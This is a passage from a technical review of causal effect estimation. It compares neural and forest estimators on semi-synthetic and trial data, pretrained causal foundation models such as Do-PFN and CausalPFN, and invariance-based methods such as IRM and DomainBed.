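where s is 1 m in the wet conditions and 5 m in the icy ones. A car stops after 32 m on the wet road. How far would it have travelled in the icy conditions?

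1. Infer the noise (abduction): 32 = 30 + 1 × noise, so the noise is 2.
2. Intervene (action): set s to 5 m.
3. Recompute (prediction): 30 + 5 × 2 = 40 m, which is just far enough to reach the obstacle.

The answer depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The equation 30 m − 5 m × noise produces the same distribution of distances on ice but gives an answer of 20 m. A flow in which more noise always means a longer distance excludes this equation. This restriction would be reasonable if the noise represented worn tyres, which lengthen stops on both roads, but wrong if it represented winter tyres, which tend to lengthen stops on wet tarmac and shorten them on ice.

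Often several values of the noise could explain what happened, as with the cyclist whom the detector missed. Gendron and colleagues give the general formula

P(y | do(x), x′, y′) = Σ P(y | do(x), u) × P(u | x′, y′), summed over the possible noise values u,

where x′ and y′ are what actually happened. For images, Pawlowski and colleagues train a second network to infer a range of plausible noise values. They tested their models on synthetic images of digits and on brain scans, but only synthetic images can come with a true counterfactual for comparison. Nobody can scan the brain that a patient would have had at another age.

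### Results on semi-synthetic data

Most tests of effect estimators use semi-synthetic data, which combine real characteristics with simulated outcomes. The infant health data, the most widely used set, come from a randomized trial of specialist home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. To imitate confounded records, the statistician Jennifer Hill removed the treated children of non-white mothers. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated children.

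Shalit and colleagues compared their networks with older methods on 1,000 simulations of these data. They also used data on a job-training programme, with real outcomes for 722 people from a randomized trial and 2,490 from an observational comparison group. The true individual effects are unknown in the job-training data, so they measured policy risk, which is roughly the share of people who would be unemployed if job training were assigned according to the estimator's predictions. The table gives results for people whose data were not used to fit the estimators.

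| Method | Infant health: typical error in individual effects | Infant health: error in average effect | Job training: policy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one per treatment | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian regression trees (BART) | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| TARNet | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Balanced variant (Wasserstein) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

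(For the job-training outcome, which is yes or no, the first method is logistic regression.)

The networks were far better at estimating individual effects in the simulations, but only slightly better at estimating the average. With real outcomes, they lost their advantage over the causal forest, which had the lowest policy risk of all the methods. A causal forest combines many decision trees that split people into groups with different treatment effects. Balancing did not improve the policy risk. Shalit and colleagues attribute its small benefit on these data to the evaluation using only the randomized people, whose treatment groups were already alike.

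Shi and colleagues tested Dragonnet on data from a 2018 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC). The data combine real birth and infant death records with simulated outcomes. They used 101 data sets, after excluding those in which Dragonnet could predict the treatment with more than 90% accuracy, because the treated and untreated groups barely overlap in such data sets. When calculating the average effect, they also left out individual cases whose estimated propensity score was too close to 0 or 1, and the choice of cut-off changed the ranking of the methods.

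| Average error in the average effect | Keep scores of 0.01–0.99 | Keep 0.03–0.97 | Keep 0.1–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| TARNet with targeted regularization | 1.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Dragonnet | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Dragonnet with targeted regularization | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The paper's main results use the first column, where Dragonnet's error is less than half of TARNet's, but TARNet does better with the strictest cut-off. Much of Dragonnet's advantage therefore seems to come from cases that almost always, or almost never, receive treatment. Dragonnet with targeted regularization improved on TARNet in only 46% of the data sets, by an average of 2.37, and was worse in the rest by an average of 0.01.

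Some evidence suggests that Dragonnet works for the intended reason. It predicted outcomes less accurately than TARNet but estimated effects better, and its advantage grew with the number of characteristics that influenced only the outcome. Training the summary on treatment alone, and the outcome branches afterwards, gave an error of 1.49, compared with 0.55 for Dragonnet.

The same data show that a doubly robust correction can greatly increase error. In data sets where TARNet's estimate was poor, its average error was 28.5. An older method that applies the correction after training raised that error to 176, while targeted regularization lowered it slightly to 27.4. Shi and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation for the difference.

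### How a simulation favours an estimator

In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) traced much of TARNet's clear advantage over causal forests on the infant health data to the formulas used to simulate the outcomes. (CATE stands for conditional average treatment effect.) The outcome with treatment is a weighted sum of the child's characteristics minus a constant, while the outcome without treatment is an exponential function of nearly the same sum.

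This suits TARNet because its shared summary can learn the sum once for both branches. A causal forest is poorly suited because it estimates the effect directly, which helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. Here the effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve. Forests also predict by averaging similar cases, which works badly where the exponential is steep.

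Curth and van der Schaar then added the untreated outcome to the treated one, keeping the characteristics and treatments the same. This cancelled out the exponential, so the effect became a weighted sum. The causal forest now performed best throughout, and networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests.

The usual practice of reporting average error made the original gap look larger. The standard deviation of the individual effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 simulations, so a few simulations with very large effects dominated the average. Forests beat the networks in simulations where the effects varied little.

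A dataset from the 2016 ACIC competition has the opposite bias. Its designers converted 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before calculating the outcomes, and decision trees represent such splits very easily. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the converted variables to both networks and forests, the networks improved substantially and the forests performed the same as before. The effect varies widely in 43 of the competition's 77 settings and is constant in only two, which favours methods that predict the two outcomes separately.

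*Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, by Curth, Svensson and colleagues, is a longer version of the critique and adds that semi-synthetic data need not resemble real data. Curth and van der Schaar see the Twins data as a promising exception. Each twin serves as the other's counterfactual, so both outcomes are real. Twins still differ, however, and researchers must decide which twin's outcome to hide from the estimator.

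Recent papers compare more methods, but many still rely on simulations. *GeoACE* (2026) compares its estimator with eleven others, including forests and BART. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) reports an average error on synthetic data 36.4% lower than that of the best of 13 competing methods. The infant health example shows that a small change to the simulated outcomes could eliminate an advantage of that size.

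### Tests with real outcomes

Yu and Sun used outcomes from 12 large randomized trials instead of simulated ones. They repeatedly drew biased samples from each trial to imitate observational records, which gave 43,200 data sets. They trained 16 estimators on these samples and tested the estimators on other people from the same trial.

They could score the estimators without knowing any individual effect. If τ is the true effect and τ̂ the estimate, then

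average of (τ̂ − τ)² = average of τ̂² − 2 × average of (τ̂ × τ) + average of τ².

The last term is the same for every estimator, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The middle term requires only a quantity that equals τ on average. If treatment is assigned by coin toss, that quantity is 2y for treated people and −2y for untreated people. For severe patients it averages 30% − 50% = −20 points. Yu and Sun used a doubly robust refinement of this quantity, which is safe in a trial because the probability of treatment is known, which makes the product of errors zero.

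Of all the fitted estimators, 62% had a larger error than simply predicting no effect for anyone. The table shows six of the 16.

| Estimator | Share of data sets where it was best | Share where it did worse than predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, treatment as one input | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| Ridge regression, treatment as one input | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| Dragonnet | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| Doubly robust, with ridge regression | 6.1% | 59.2% |
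| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| Double machine learning, with boosted trees | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Nine of the 16 estimators used double machine learning, doubly robust scores or related corrections. One of these nine came first on only about 30% of the data sets. On data sets where predicting the same effect for everyone did better than predicting zero effect, 80% of the estimators did worse than that constant prediction.

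These results weaken the case for complicated estimators, but they do not show that the theory is wrong. Predicting zero is hard to beat when real effects are small and outcomes are noisy. A model that receives the treatment as one input among many tends to estimate effects close to zero, which is the weakness TARNet was meant to fix. If most effects in these trials were small, that tendency would have helped. Dragonnet was the only neural design in the comparison, and Yu and Sun acknowledge that other deep learning models could add to the findings. They recommend tuning estimators for each problem and checking them against the zero prediction whenever trial data exist.

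### Confounders missing from the records

Simulated outcomes let researchers measure estimation error, the distance between an estimate and the right answer when the causal assumptions hold. They cannot show whether those assumptions hold in real records. In the infant health data, the outcome depends only on characteristics that every estimator receives, plus random noise, so there can be no unmeasured confounder. Yu and Sun used real outcomes but created the confounding themselves when they drew the biased samples.

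As in the camera example, we cannot tell from the records whether a confounder is missing. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) calls this the main drawback of estimating effects by adjustment.

Double robustness does not correct for a confounder that was never recorded. If the hospital never recorded severity, the doubly robust estimate is still the misleading +13.5 points, even if both models are exactly right about the recorded data and cross-fitting reveals no problem.

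A randomized trial of the same treatment in similar patients could expose the mistake. The job-training data include a randomized trial, but Shalit and colleagues trained their estimators on the randomized and observational groups together, so their results do not show what the estimators would have produced from the observational records alone. Where no trial exists, an analyst can use the marginal sensitivity model to report a range of effects, but has to guess Γ.

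## Experiments on networks pretrained on simulated causal systems

TARNet, Dragonnet and causal forests are trained from scratch on each new data set, and an analyst has to choose and tune one of them without seeing a true effect. In 2025, three research groups proposed doing most of this work once, in advance. They trained networks on many simulated data sets with known effects, then applied them to new data without further training. Stith and colleagues call such networks causal foundation models.

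### Training on simulated interventions

These models are prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers (the type of network behind language models) that take a table of data as input. The best-known example, TabPFN, receives some rows with labels and some without, and predicts the missing labels in one pass. It does this through in-context learning, meaning that its weights stay fixed and it learns about the new table only from its input.

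TabPFN predicts what someone would observe. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a similar network to predict the results of interventions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, with its graph, equations and noise.
2. Run the model to produce a table of characteristics, treatments and outcomes, as an observer would record them.
3. Generate new cases, set their treatment from outside and compute their outcomes.
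4. Show the network the observational table and the characteristics and treatment of each new case. Adjust its weights to make the simulated outcomes more probable under its predictions.

The loss for one case is −log q(outcome | do(treatment), characteristics, table), where q is the probability the network gives to the outcome that occurred. Training took 48 hours on a single graphics card.

To check whether the simulated interventions mattered, Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same systems to predict ordinary observations. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions much better than Dont-PFN. Where the treatment was independent of the other characteristics, ordinary prediction networks did about as well as Do-PFN, as expected when there is no confounding.

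### Why the result is approximate Bayesian inference

The two-lamp example illustrates what such a network learns. Suppose a simulator produces three kinds of machine equally often: the copying machine, the hidden-coin machine and a machine in which each lamp has its own coin. The network receives a record of the lamps and predicts whether Y will light up if someone switches X on.

Y always lights up in the copying machine and lights up half the time in the other two, so the best prediction without any records is 66.7%. If the lamps have matched for ten minutes in a row, nearly all the simulated machines with that record are copying or hidden-coin machines, in equal numbers, because machines with separate coins produce it only once in 1,024 runs. Y lights up in 75% of these cases. A network that predicts probability q has an average loss of −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q), which is smallest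 at q = 75%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It weights each model's prediction by how probable the model is after seeing the table:

P(outcome | do(treatment), table) = Σ P(outcome | do(treatment), model) × P(model | table), summed over all models.

The prior is how often the simulator generates each kind of system. Training on enough simulated cases pushes the network directly towards the weighted average, so nobody has to calculate the probability of each model. The approximation can fail for tables unlike those the simulator generates.

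Another million minutes of matching lamps would leave the prediction at 75%. If the simulator had produced nine copying machines for every hidden-coin machine, the prediction would have been 95% from the same records. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore still applies to pretrained networks. The assumptions that an analyst would otherwise write into a causal graph are built into the simulator, where a user may not notice them.

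### The assumptions in three simulators

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh et al., 2025) and *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen et al., 2025) differ in which systems they simulate. Ma and colleagues call their design CausalFM.

| Network | Simulated systems | What the network predicts | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many random graphs, including some with hidden confounders | The outcome under a given treatment | 7.3 million |
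| CausalPFN | Systems whose measured characteristics include every confounder | The average outcome under a given treatment | 20 million |
| CausalFM | A separate simulator and network for each of three settings | The difference between the two outcomes | 2.7 million |

CausalFM's three settings are back-door adjustment, the front-door graph and instrumental variables. The instrumental-variable setting allows the hidden confounder to raise or lower the outcome, but not to change the size of the treatment's effect. The analyst has to decide which setting applies, just as with a conventional estimator.

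Ma and colleagues object to Do-PFN's broad prior because the model's answer may never settle on the true effect, however much data it receives. In line with this objection, Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the average of their network's predictions converges to the truth as the table grows if and only if the simulated systems make the quantity identifiable.

Such a guarantee holds only if the real system satisfies the simulator's assumptions. CausalPFN's assumptions exclude the hidden-coin machine. If a network were trained on lamp machines that meet those assumptions, its answer would approach 100% as the record of matching lamps grew, even if a hidden coin controlled both lamps.

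### Predictions when the data do not settle the effect

Do-PFN's predictions are meant to reflect this kind of doubt. Robertson and colleagues tested it on simulated systems with a hidden confounder, where the effect was not identifiable. Its predictions were suitably spread out, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should have. It also predicted better than the competing methods. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to subtle traces of the causal structure in the data. Such traces depend on restrictions on the equations. According to Stith and colleagues, Do-PFN's simulator always adds noise to the other influences on a variable, and real systems need not work that way.

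The network is well calibrated only on average over the simulated systems. In the lamp example, a prediction of 75% is perfectly calibrated across all the machines with a long matching record, but wrong for each of them. A user also cannot tell from this figure whether the network is unsure about the wiring or expects Y to light up three times in four. A network trained on simulations of both wirings to predict each machine's average outcome would show the difference, because it would put half its probability on 50% and half on 100%.

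Even then, an interval from the network can be narrower than the range the data allow. If 99% of the simulated machines with matching lamps were copying machines, a 95% interval could contain only the value 100%, although 50% would fit the records equally well. Some networks now report ranges for this reason. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network to output bounds on an effect for hidden confounders of different strengths, though the analyst must still choose the strength, as with Γ.

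### Results against estimators trained on each data set

The papers that introduced these networks all reported strong results. Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN had the best average performance on the infant health, job-training and ACIC data. Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six small causal graphs and found that it did about as well as a method that received the true graph. They drew the parameters of the test systems in much the same way as those of the training systems, which favours Do-PFN. For two sets of real records, on phone sales and law school admissions, they computed the "true" outcomes from models built on widely accepted graphs, so those tests measure agreement with the models.

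Stith and colleagues compared all three networks on data about job training and later earnings. They combined the trained group with each of two comparison groups from national surveys, producing datasets of 16,177 and 2,675 people. A generative model fitted to the real records supplied the outcomes under both treatments, and by construction there were no hidden confounders. The conventional estimators were tuned automatically.

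| Method | Typical error in individual effects, in thousands (larger / smaller data set) | Relative error in average effect (larger / smaller) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 / 14.00 | 17% / 24% | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 / 20.20 | 88% / 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 / 22.27 | 94% / 95% | 31 s |
| Separate model for each treatment | 9.04 / 13.65 | 28% / 4% | 1,803 s |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 / 15.45 | 34% / 29% | 1,808 s |
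| Doubly robust, with a causal forest | 13.45 / 24.09 | 89% / 64% | 1,821 s |

CausalPFN roughly matched the best tuned estimator. Do-PFN and CausalFM predicted effects close to zero and so missed most of the average effect. The difference in speed is real but partly due to the test's tuning budget. The researchers gave each underlying model 900 seconds for tuning, so two models account for almost all of the 1,803 seconds in the fourth row.

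### One causal system seen in four ways

The job-training data cannot show how the networks perform when an analyst has different information about the same system. To test this, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated systems in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*. In each, a confounder U affects the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable M. The researchers tested the estimators on the same cases and target effects but varied which extra variables they received: the confounder, the intermediate variable, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder.

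The comparison also included TabPFN, which has no causal training. TabPFN estimated the terms of a conventional formula suited to each view, and this combination had the lowest error in three of the four views. In the back-door view, for example, the most accurate method was a doubly robust estimator that used TabPFN's predictions. CausalFM had the lowest error in the view with the instrument. The simulated systems satisfy its assumption that the confounder does not change the treatment's effect, which may have helped. CausalPFN and Do-PFN received the instrument and the noisy measurements as ordinary columns, with nothing to mark their roles, which put both models at a disadvantage.

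Jung and colleagues then altered the systems to see how the estimates responded. The outcome equation is

outcome = μ(X) + γ(X) × U + β(X) × M + noise,

where X stands for the measured characteristics. Reversing the sign of γ changes the confounding but leaves the effect alone, while doubling β doubles the effect. CausalPFN's estimates changed too much when only the confounding changed. This follows from its assumptions whenever U is hidden. If the true effect is 2 and confounding adds 1, an estimator that assumes no hidden confounder reports 3. After the reversal it reports 1, though the effect is still 2. Do-PFN had the opposite weakness and tracked real changes in the effect poorly. The TabPFN combinations generally made smaller errors of both kinds.

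The ranking on semi-synthetic data depended on the data set. A TabPFN combination did best on the 2016 ACIC data, with a mean squared error of 1.1, compared with 3.2 for CausalPFN and 31.5 for Do-PFN. On the job-training data, CausalPFN did best with the larger comparison group and the balanced variant of TARNet did best with the smaller one. CausalPFN's typical error with the larger group was about 3,300 in this study and 8,970 in Stith and colleagues' study, so the two set-ups must have differed and the raw errors are not comparable.

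The researchers also used real outcomes measured before treatment began in three randomized trials, such as earnings before the offer of a re-employment bonus. A treatment cannot change the past, so the true effect is exactly zero for everyone. CausalFM came first in one trial and second in the other two. But a network that predicts almost no effect for anything will do well on this test, and CausalFM had missed about 95% of the average effect in the job-training data. The trials also assigned treatment at random, so the test can show whether a network mistakes noise for an effect but provides little evidence about how it handles confounding.

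### When the simulator differs from reality

A poorly chosen simulator can distort an estimate even when the records contain every confounder. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls this prior-induced confounding bias. If a simulator rarely produced treatment choices as lopsided as those in the hospital example, a network trained on it might adjust too little for severity and give an estimate too close to the misleading +13.5 points. Stith and colleagues report that some existing networks have this kind of bias, probably because their simulators contain too little confounding, and that a correction applied after prediction can remove it. They found no published research on what makes a good simulator for causal networks.

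Evidence from realistic settings is still limited. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) simulated data from real-world scenarios. According to Stith and colleagues, it found signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, though the researchers may not have applied CausalPFN's calibration step. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, cite the same work as evidence of weak performance on medical data unlike the simulated training data.

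### Partial graphs and adaptation to the data

One remedy is to let analysts tell the network what they know. Stith and colleagues describe 2026 work in which Reuter and colleagues built a network that accepts a list of which variables influence which, directly or indirectly. The analyst can leave any entry blank. The network's accuracy improved considerably with this information. In the lamp example, if an engineer entered the fact that no wire runs from X to Y, the prediction would fall from 75% to the correct 50%. Knowing that a wire does run from X to Y would determine the correct prediction only if the simulator had no machines in which a hidden coin also affects Y.

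Ma and Wolfinger instead use the data to choose an estimation method. They have TabPFN summarize the cases in three ways, based on how it predicts the outcome from the characteristics and treatment, the outcome from the characteristics alone, or the treatment. A fourth summary contains only the standardized characteristics. They check how similar the outcomes of neighbouring cases are in each summary, then estimate effects by comparing neighbours in the summary where outcomes are most similar. They report that this method has the best average rank on the infant health, ACIC and job-training data.

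This check can detect a summary that organizes the observed outcomes badly, but not a hidden confounder. Ma and Wolfinger state that their method still relies on the standard identification assumptions.

### Both outcomes of the same case

A simulator can produce something no real record contains, namely the same person's outcome with and without treatment. Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from one outcome per person, so they miss how the two are related. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, train networks to predict the pair. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without treatment, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

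variance of individual effects = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀.

When ρ is positive, noise that affects both outcomes partly cancels in their difference, which makes the effect easier to learn. Danisman and colleagues report better estimates and uncertainty ranges in most of their tests.

Real data do not determine the correlation ρ, since the two models have different values of ρ but identical trial results. Each outcome has a variance of 0.25 in both models. If treatment does nothing, ρ is 1 and the individual effects have zero variance. If treatment reverses every patient's outcome, ρ is −1 and the variance is 1. A network that treats the outcomes as independent would estimate this variance as 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. A jointly trained network would estimate an average of the two variances, weighted by how often its simulator produced each model. Calculating how many patients a treatment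 harms requires ρ, although the average effect doesn't depend on it.

### Learned warnings

Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, add warnings to the estimates. Their network, built at the company ProfitOps, reads time series from sources such as factory sensors. For each pair of variables it estimates an effect, the probability that the true effect is zero and the probability that the effect is identifiable. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, including for systems in which a confounder produces the whole correlation. The researchers then score each possible causal link as

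size of the effect × (1 − probability of no effect) × probability that the effect is identifiable.

They report that the network ranks pairs with an effect above pairs without one 99% of the time. On a standard chemical-plant benchmark with 52 variables, it scored 0.96 for ranking causal links, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A conventional method fitted to those data scored 1.00. On protein-signalling data the network scored only 0.63, though two conventional methods scored below 0.5.

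These warnings depend on the simulator as much as the estimates do. For two matching lamps, the probability of no effect would be the share of hidden-coin machines among the simulated machines that fit the record. Talupula and Sharma describe the signals as learned heuristics without formal guarantees. They also ran the network on 1,275 variables from a paper mill whose true causal graph is unknown, and they treat the links it proposed as hypotheses for the mill's operators to check.

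## Experiments on training across several environments

The networks in the previous section get their causal information from a simulator. Real records can also provide causal information if they come from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or laboratory conditions. A causal mechanism should stay the same when something else changes. For example, snow blurs a camera image in the same way in Norway and Spain, although it falls more often in Norway. A predictor that relies on the causes of an outcome should therefore work equally well in both countries. Several groups have tried to find such predictors by searching for ones that work equally well in every environment.

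### Invariant causal prediction

A change of circumstances can reveal a cause, as the example of the two lamps illustrates. Suppose that on some days a visitor switches X on by hand during a randomly chosen tenth of the minutes. The records show which days had a visitor, but not what the visitor did.

| | Copying model | Hidden-coin model |
|---|---|---|
| Y lit, days without a visitor | 50% | 50% |
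| Y lit, days with a visitor | 55% | 50% |
| Y lit when X is lit, days without a visitor | 100% | 100% |
| Y lit when X is lit, days with a visitor | 100% | 91% |

If lamp Y copies lamp X, the relation between them stays the same when a visitor lights X. If a hidden coin controls both lamps, the relation weakens, because the visitor sometimes lights X while the coin keeps Y dark.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical procedure:

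1. Take every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one.
2. Predict the target from each subset, and test whether the same prediction rule, with the same spread of errors, fits all environments.
3. Report as causes only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

In the copying model, only the subset {X} passes, so the procedure returns X as a cause of Y. In the hidden-coin model, the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no causes.

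With tests at the 5% level, the list contains a false cause at most 5% of the time. The set of true direct causes is one of the subsets tested. It passes with at least 95% probability, and whenever it passes, the list can include only true direct causes. The guarantee assumes that no environment interferes with the target itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden confounder affects the target. With only one environment, the method identifies no causes, as the hierarchy theorem leads us to expect.

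In 100 simulated settings, the procedure kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the rates of competing methods reached 40% or more. Because it was cautious, it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a competing method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

Peters and colleagues also used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, from 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. To check a proposed cause, they looked at the strain without that gene, which they had kept out of the analysis. Six of the eight pairs they could check were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2% of the time, and each of the alternative methods got one or two out of eight. Eight pairs is a small sample, and the success rate fell to 9 out of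 21 when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well. Most analysts have no such experiments to check against, and *Discussion of "Causal inference using invariant prediction"* (2016) points out that this leaves them unsure whether to trust the output.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, and thirteen variables already give 8,192, so the procedure cannot work directly on the pixels of an image. Pixels also do not cause one another in any useful sense.

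### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a version for neural networks. They illustrate the problem with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both environments, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20 respectively. The best prediction from X₂ is 0.952 × X₂ in the first environment and 0.976 × X₂ in the second, with an error of about 1 in each. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the data, so the trained model relies mostly on X₂. This works until somebody intervenes on X₂, because X₂ may then bear no relation to Y.

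The strict version of invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ too, since the spread of its errors differs between the environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only that the best prediction rule stays the same. It looks for a summary Φ and a final predictor w that

minimize Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the prediction error in environment e and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the summary. This is hard to compute because each attempt at Φ requires finding the best w for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

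loss = Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ], summed over the environments.

Φ is the network's whole prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error with respect to w is not zero there, which adds a penalty. Pooling the two environments gives the prediction 0.968 × X₂. Multiplying it by 0.984 would improve it in the first environment, and multiplying it by 1.008 would in the second, so the penalty applies in both. Predicting X₁ adds no penalty. The penalty's weight λ has to be large because the penalty for using X₂ is small compared with the accuracy X₂ adds.

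### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched a random 25% of the labels. A model that identified every digit correctly would therefore predict the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

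Colour is an effect of the label here, as X₂ was an effect of Y. It is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. A model that relies on colour alone gets 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test.

| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
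| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training exceeded 85% accuracy on the training images, presumably because the network memorized some of them. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower on the training images but 50 points higher on the test images. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network that received no colour information, although nothing in IRM's training identified colour as the problem.

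IRM's success depends on the details of the set-up. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two other ways of dividing coloured digits into environments, and IRM did no better than ordinary training in either. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRM's practical penalty failed most clearly in experiments where colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

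### Proofs of failure

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the number of training environments needed grows with the number of misleading features. Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that two environments would often be enough.

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs from two countries. In the first, photographs of cows are on average 3 units greener and 1 unit brighter than those of camels. In the second, they are 1 unit greener and 3 units brighter, and the spread is the same everywhere. Neither greenness nor brightness has a stable relation to the animal, but their sum is 4 units higher for cows in both countries. The network will use this sum because it improves accuracy and incurs no penalty. Adding a third country, where cows are 2 units greener and no brighter, would show that the sum is unstable,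 because it would be only 2 units higher for cows there. No other combination of the two features would be stable across all three countries either.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove, for any number of features, that the best solution of the IRM objective uses only stable features if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise always uses unstable ones. The proof assumes that the image is a linear function of the features, that the features are normally distributed and that the data are unlimited. The coloured digits have one unstable feature and two environments, which is enough environments, though images of digits are not linear in this sense. A driving image has far more features that vary with place and season than any manufacturer has test regions.

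More environments may not help when the relation between features and images is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs near the training data and all features elsewhere. With 100 unstable features, it can agree with the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training cases and incur almost no penalty. In a new environment far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary network, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough.

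The proof shows that the objective permits this predictor, but not that training would find it. Even so, the proof undermines the reason for using IRM, which was to guarantee good behaviour far from the training data. If the training environments cover everything the system will meet, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, did more than any other comparison to dampen expectations. Domain generalization usually means training on several environments, or domains, in order to predict well in a new one. The paper introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image collections, hiding one environment at a time. This required training 45,900 networks.

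For each method, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as λ, and selected the best combination in three ways.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary / IRM | Average of all seven collections: ordinary / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
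| Images from the test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

(The figures for coloured digits average over all three environments as the hidden one, so they are not comparable with the earlier 66.9%.)

Under each way of choosing settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings with images from the test environment, which an engineer would not have. Choosing by accuracy on held-out training images favours settings that make the penalty ineffective, because a network that uses colour scores about 85% on those images and one that uses shape scores at most 75%. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used the best of 50 random settings, with a λ of about 91,000.

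Even when test images guide model selection, IRM's higher average comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, ordinary training averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0%. The other datasets may not contain the kind of shortcut IRM was designed to remove.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their version of ordinary training outperformed all previously published results on four standard collections. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. Randomly recolouring the digits, for example, would stop a network from relying on colour. Choosing that alteration requires knowing that colour should not matter, which is a causal assumption.

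*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties also disappoint because they increase training error, which harms predictions everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that error. This may help on ordinary photographs, but on the coloured digits the right answer necessarily has a higher training error than the shortcut.

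### Causal representation learning

IRM is designed to keep the stable features and drop the rest. Causal representation learning has the larger goal of recovering the causal variables behind raw data and the causal graph that connects them. For a camera image, the variables could include the light and the distance to the next car.

Data from a single environment are not enough without further assumptions. Suppose light and distance vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then (light + distance)/√2 and (light − distance)/√2 also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A network whose summary contains these two mixtures explains the images exactly as well as one with light and distance in its summary. But the mixtures are useless for predicting a lamp's effect, because a lamp changes both at once.

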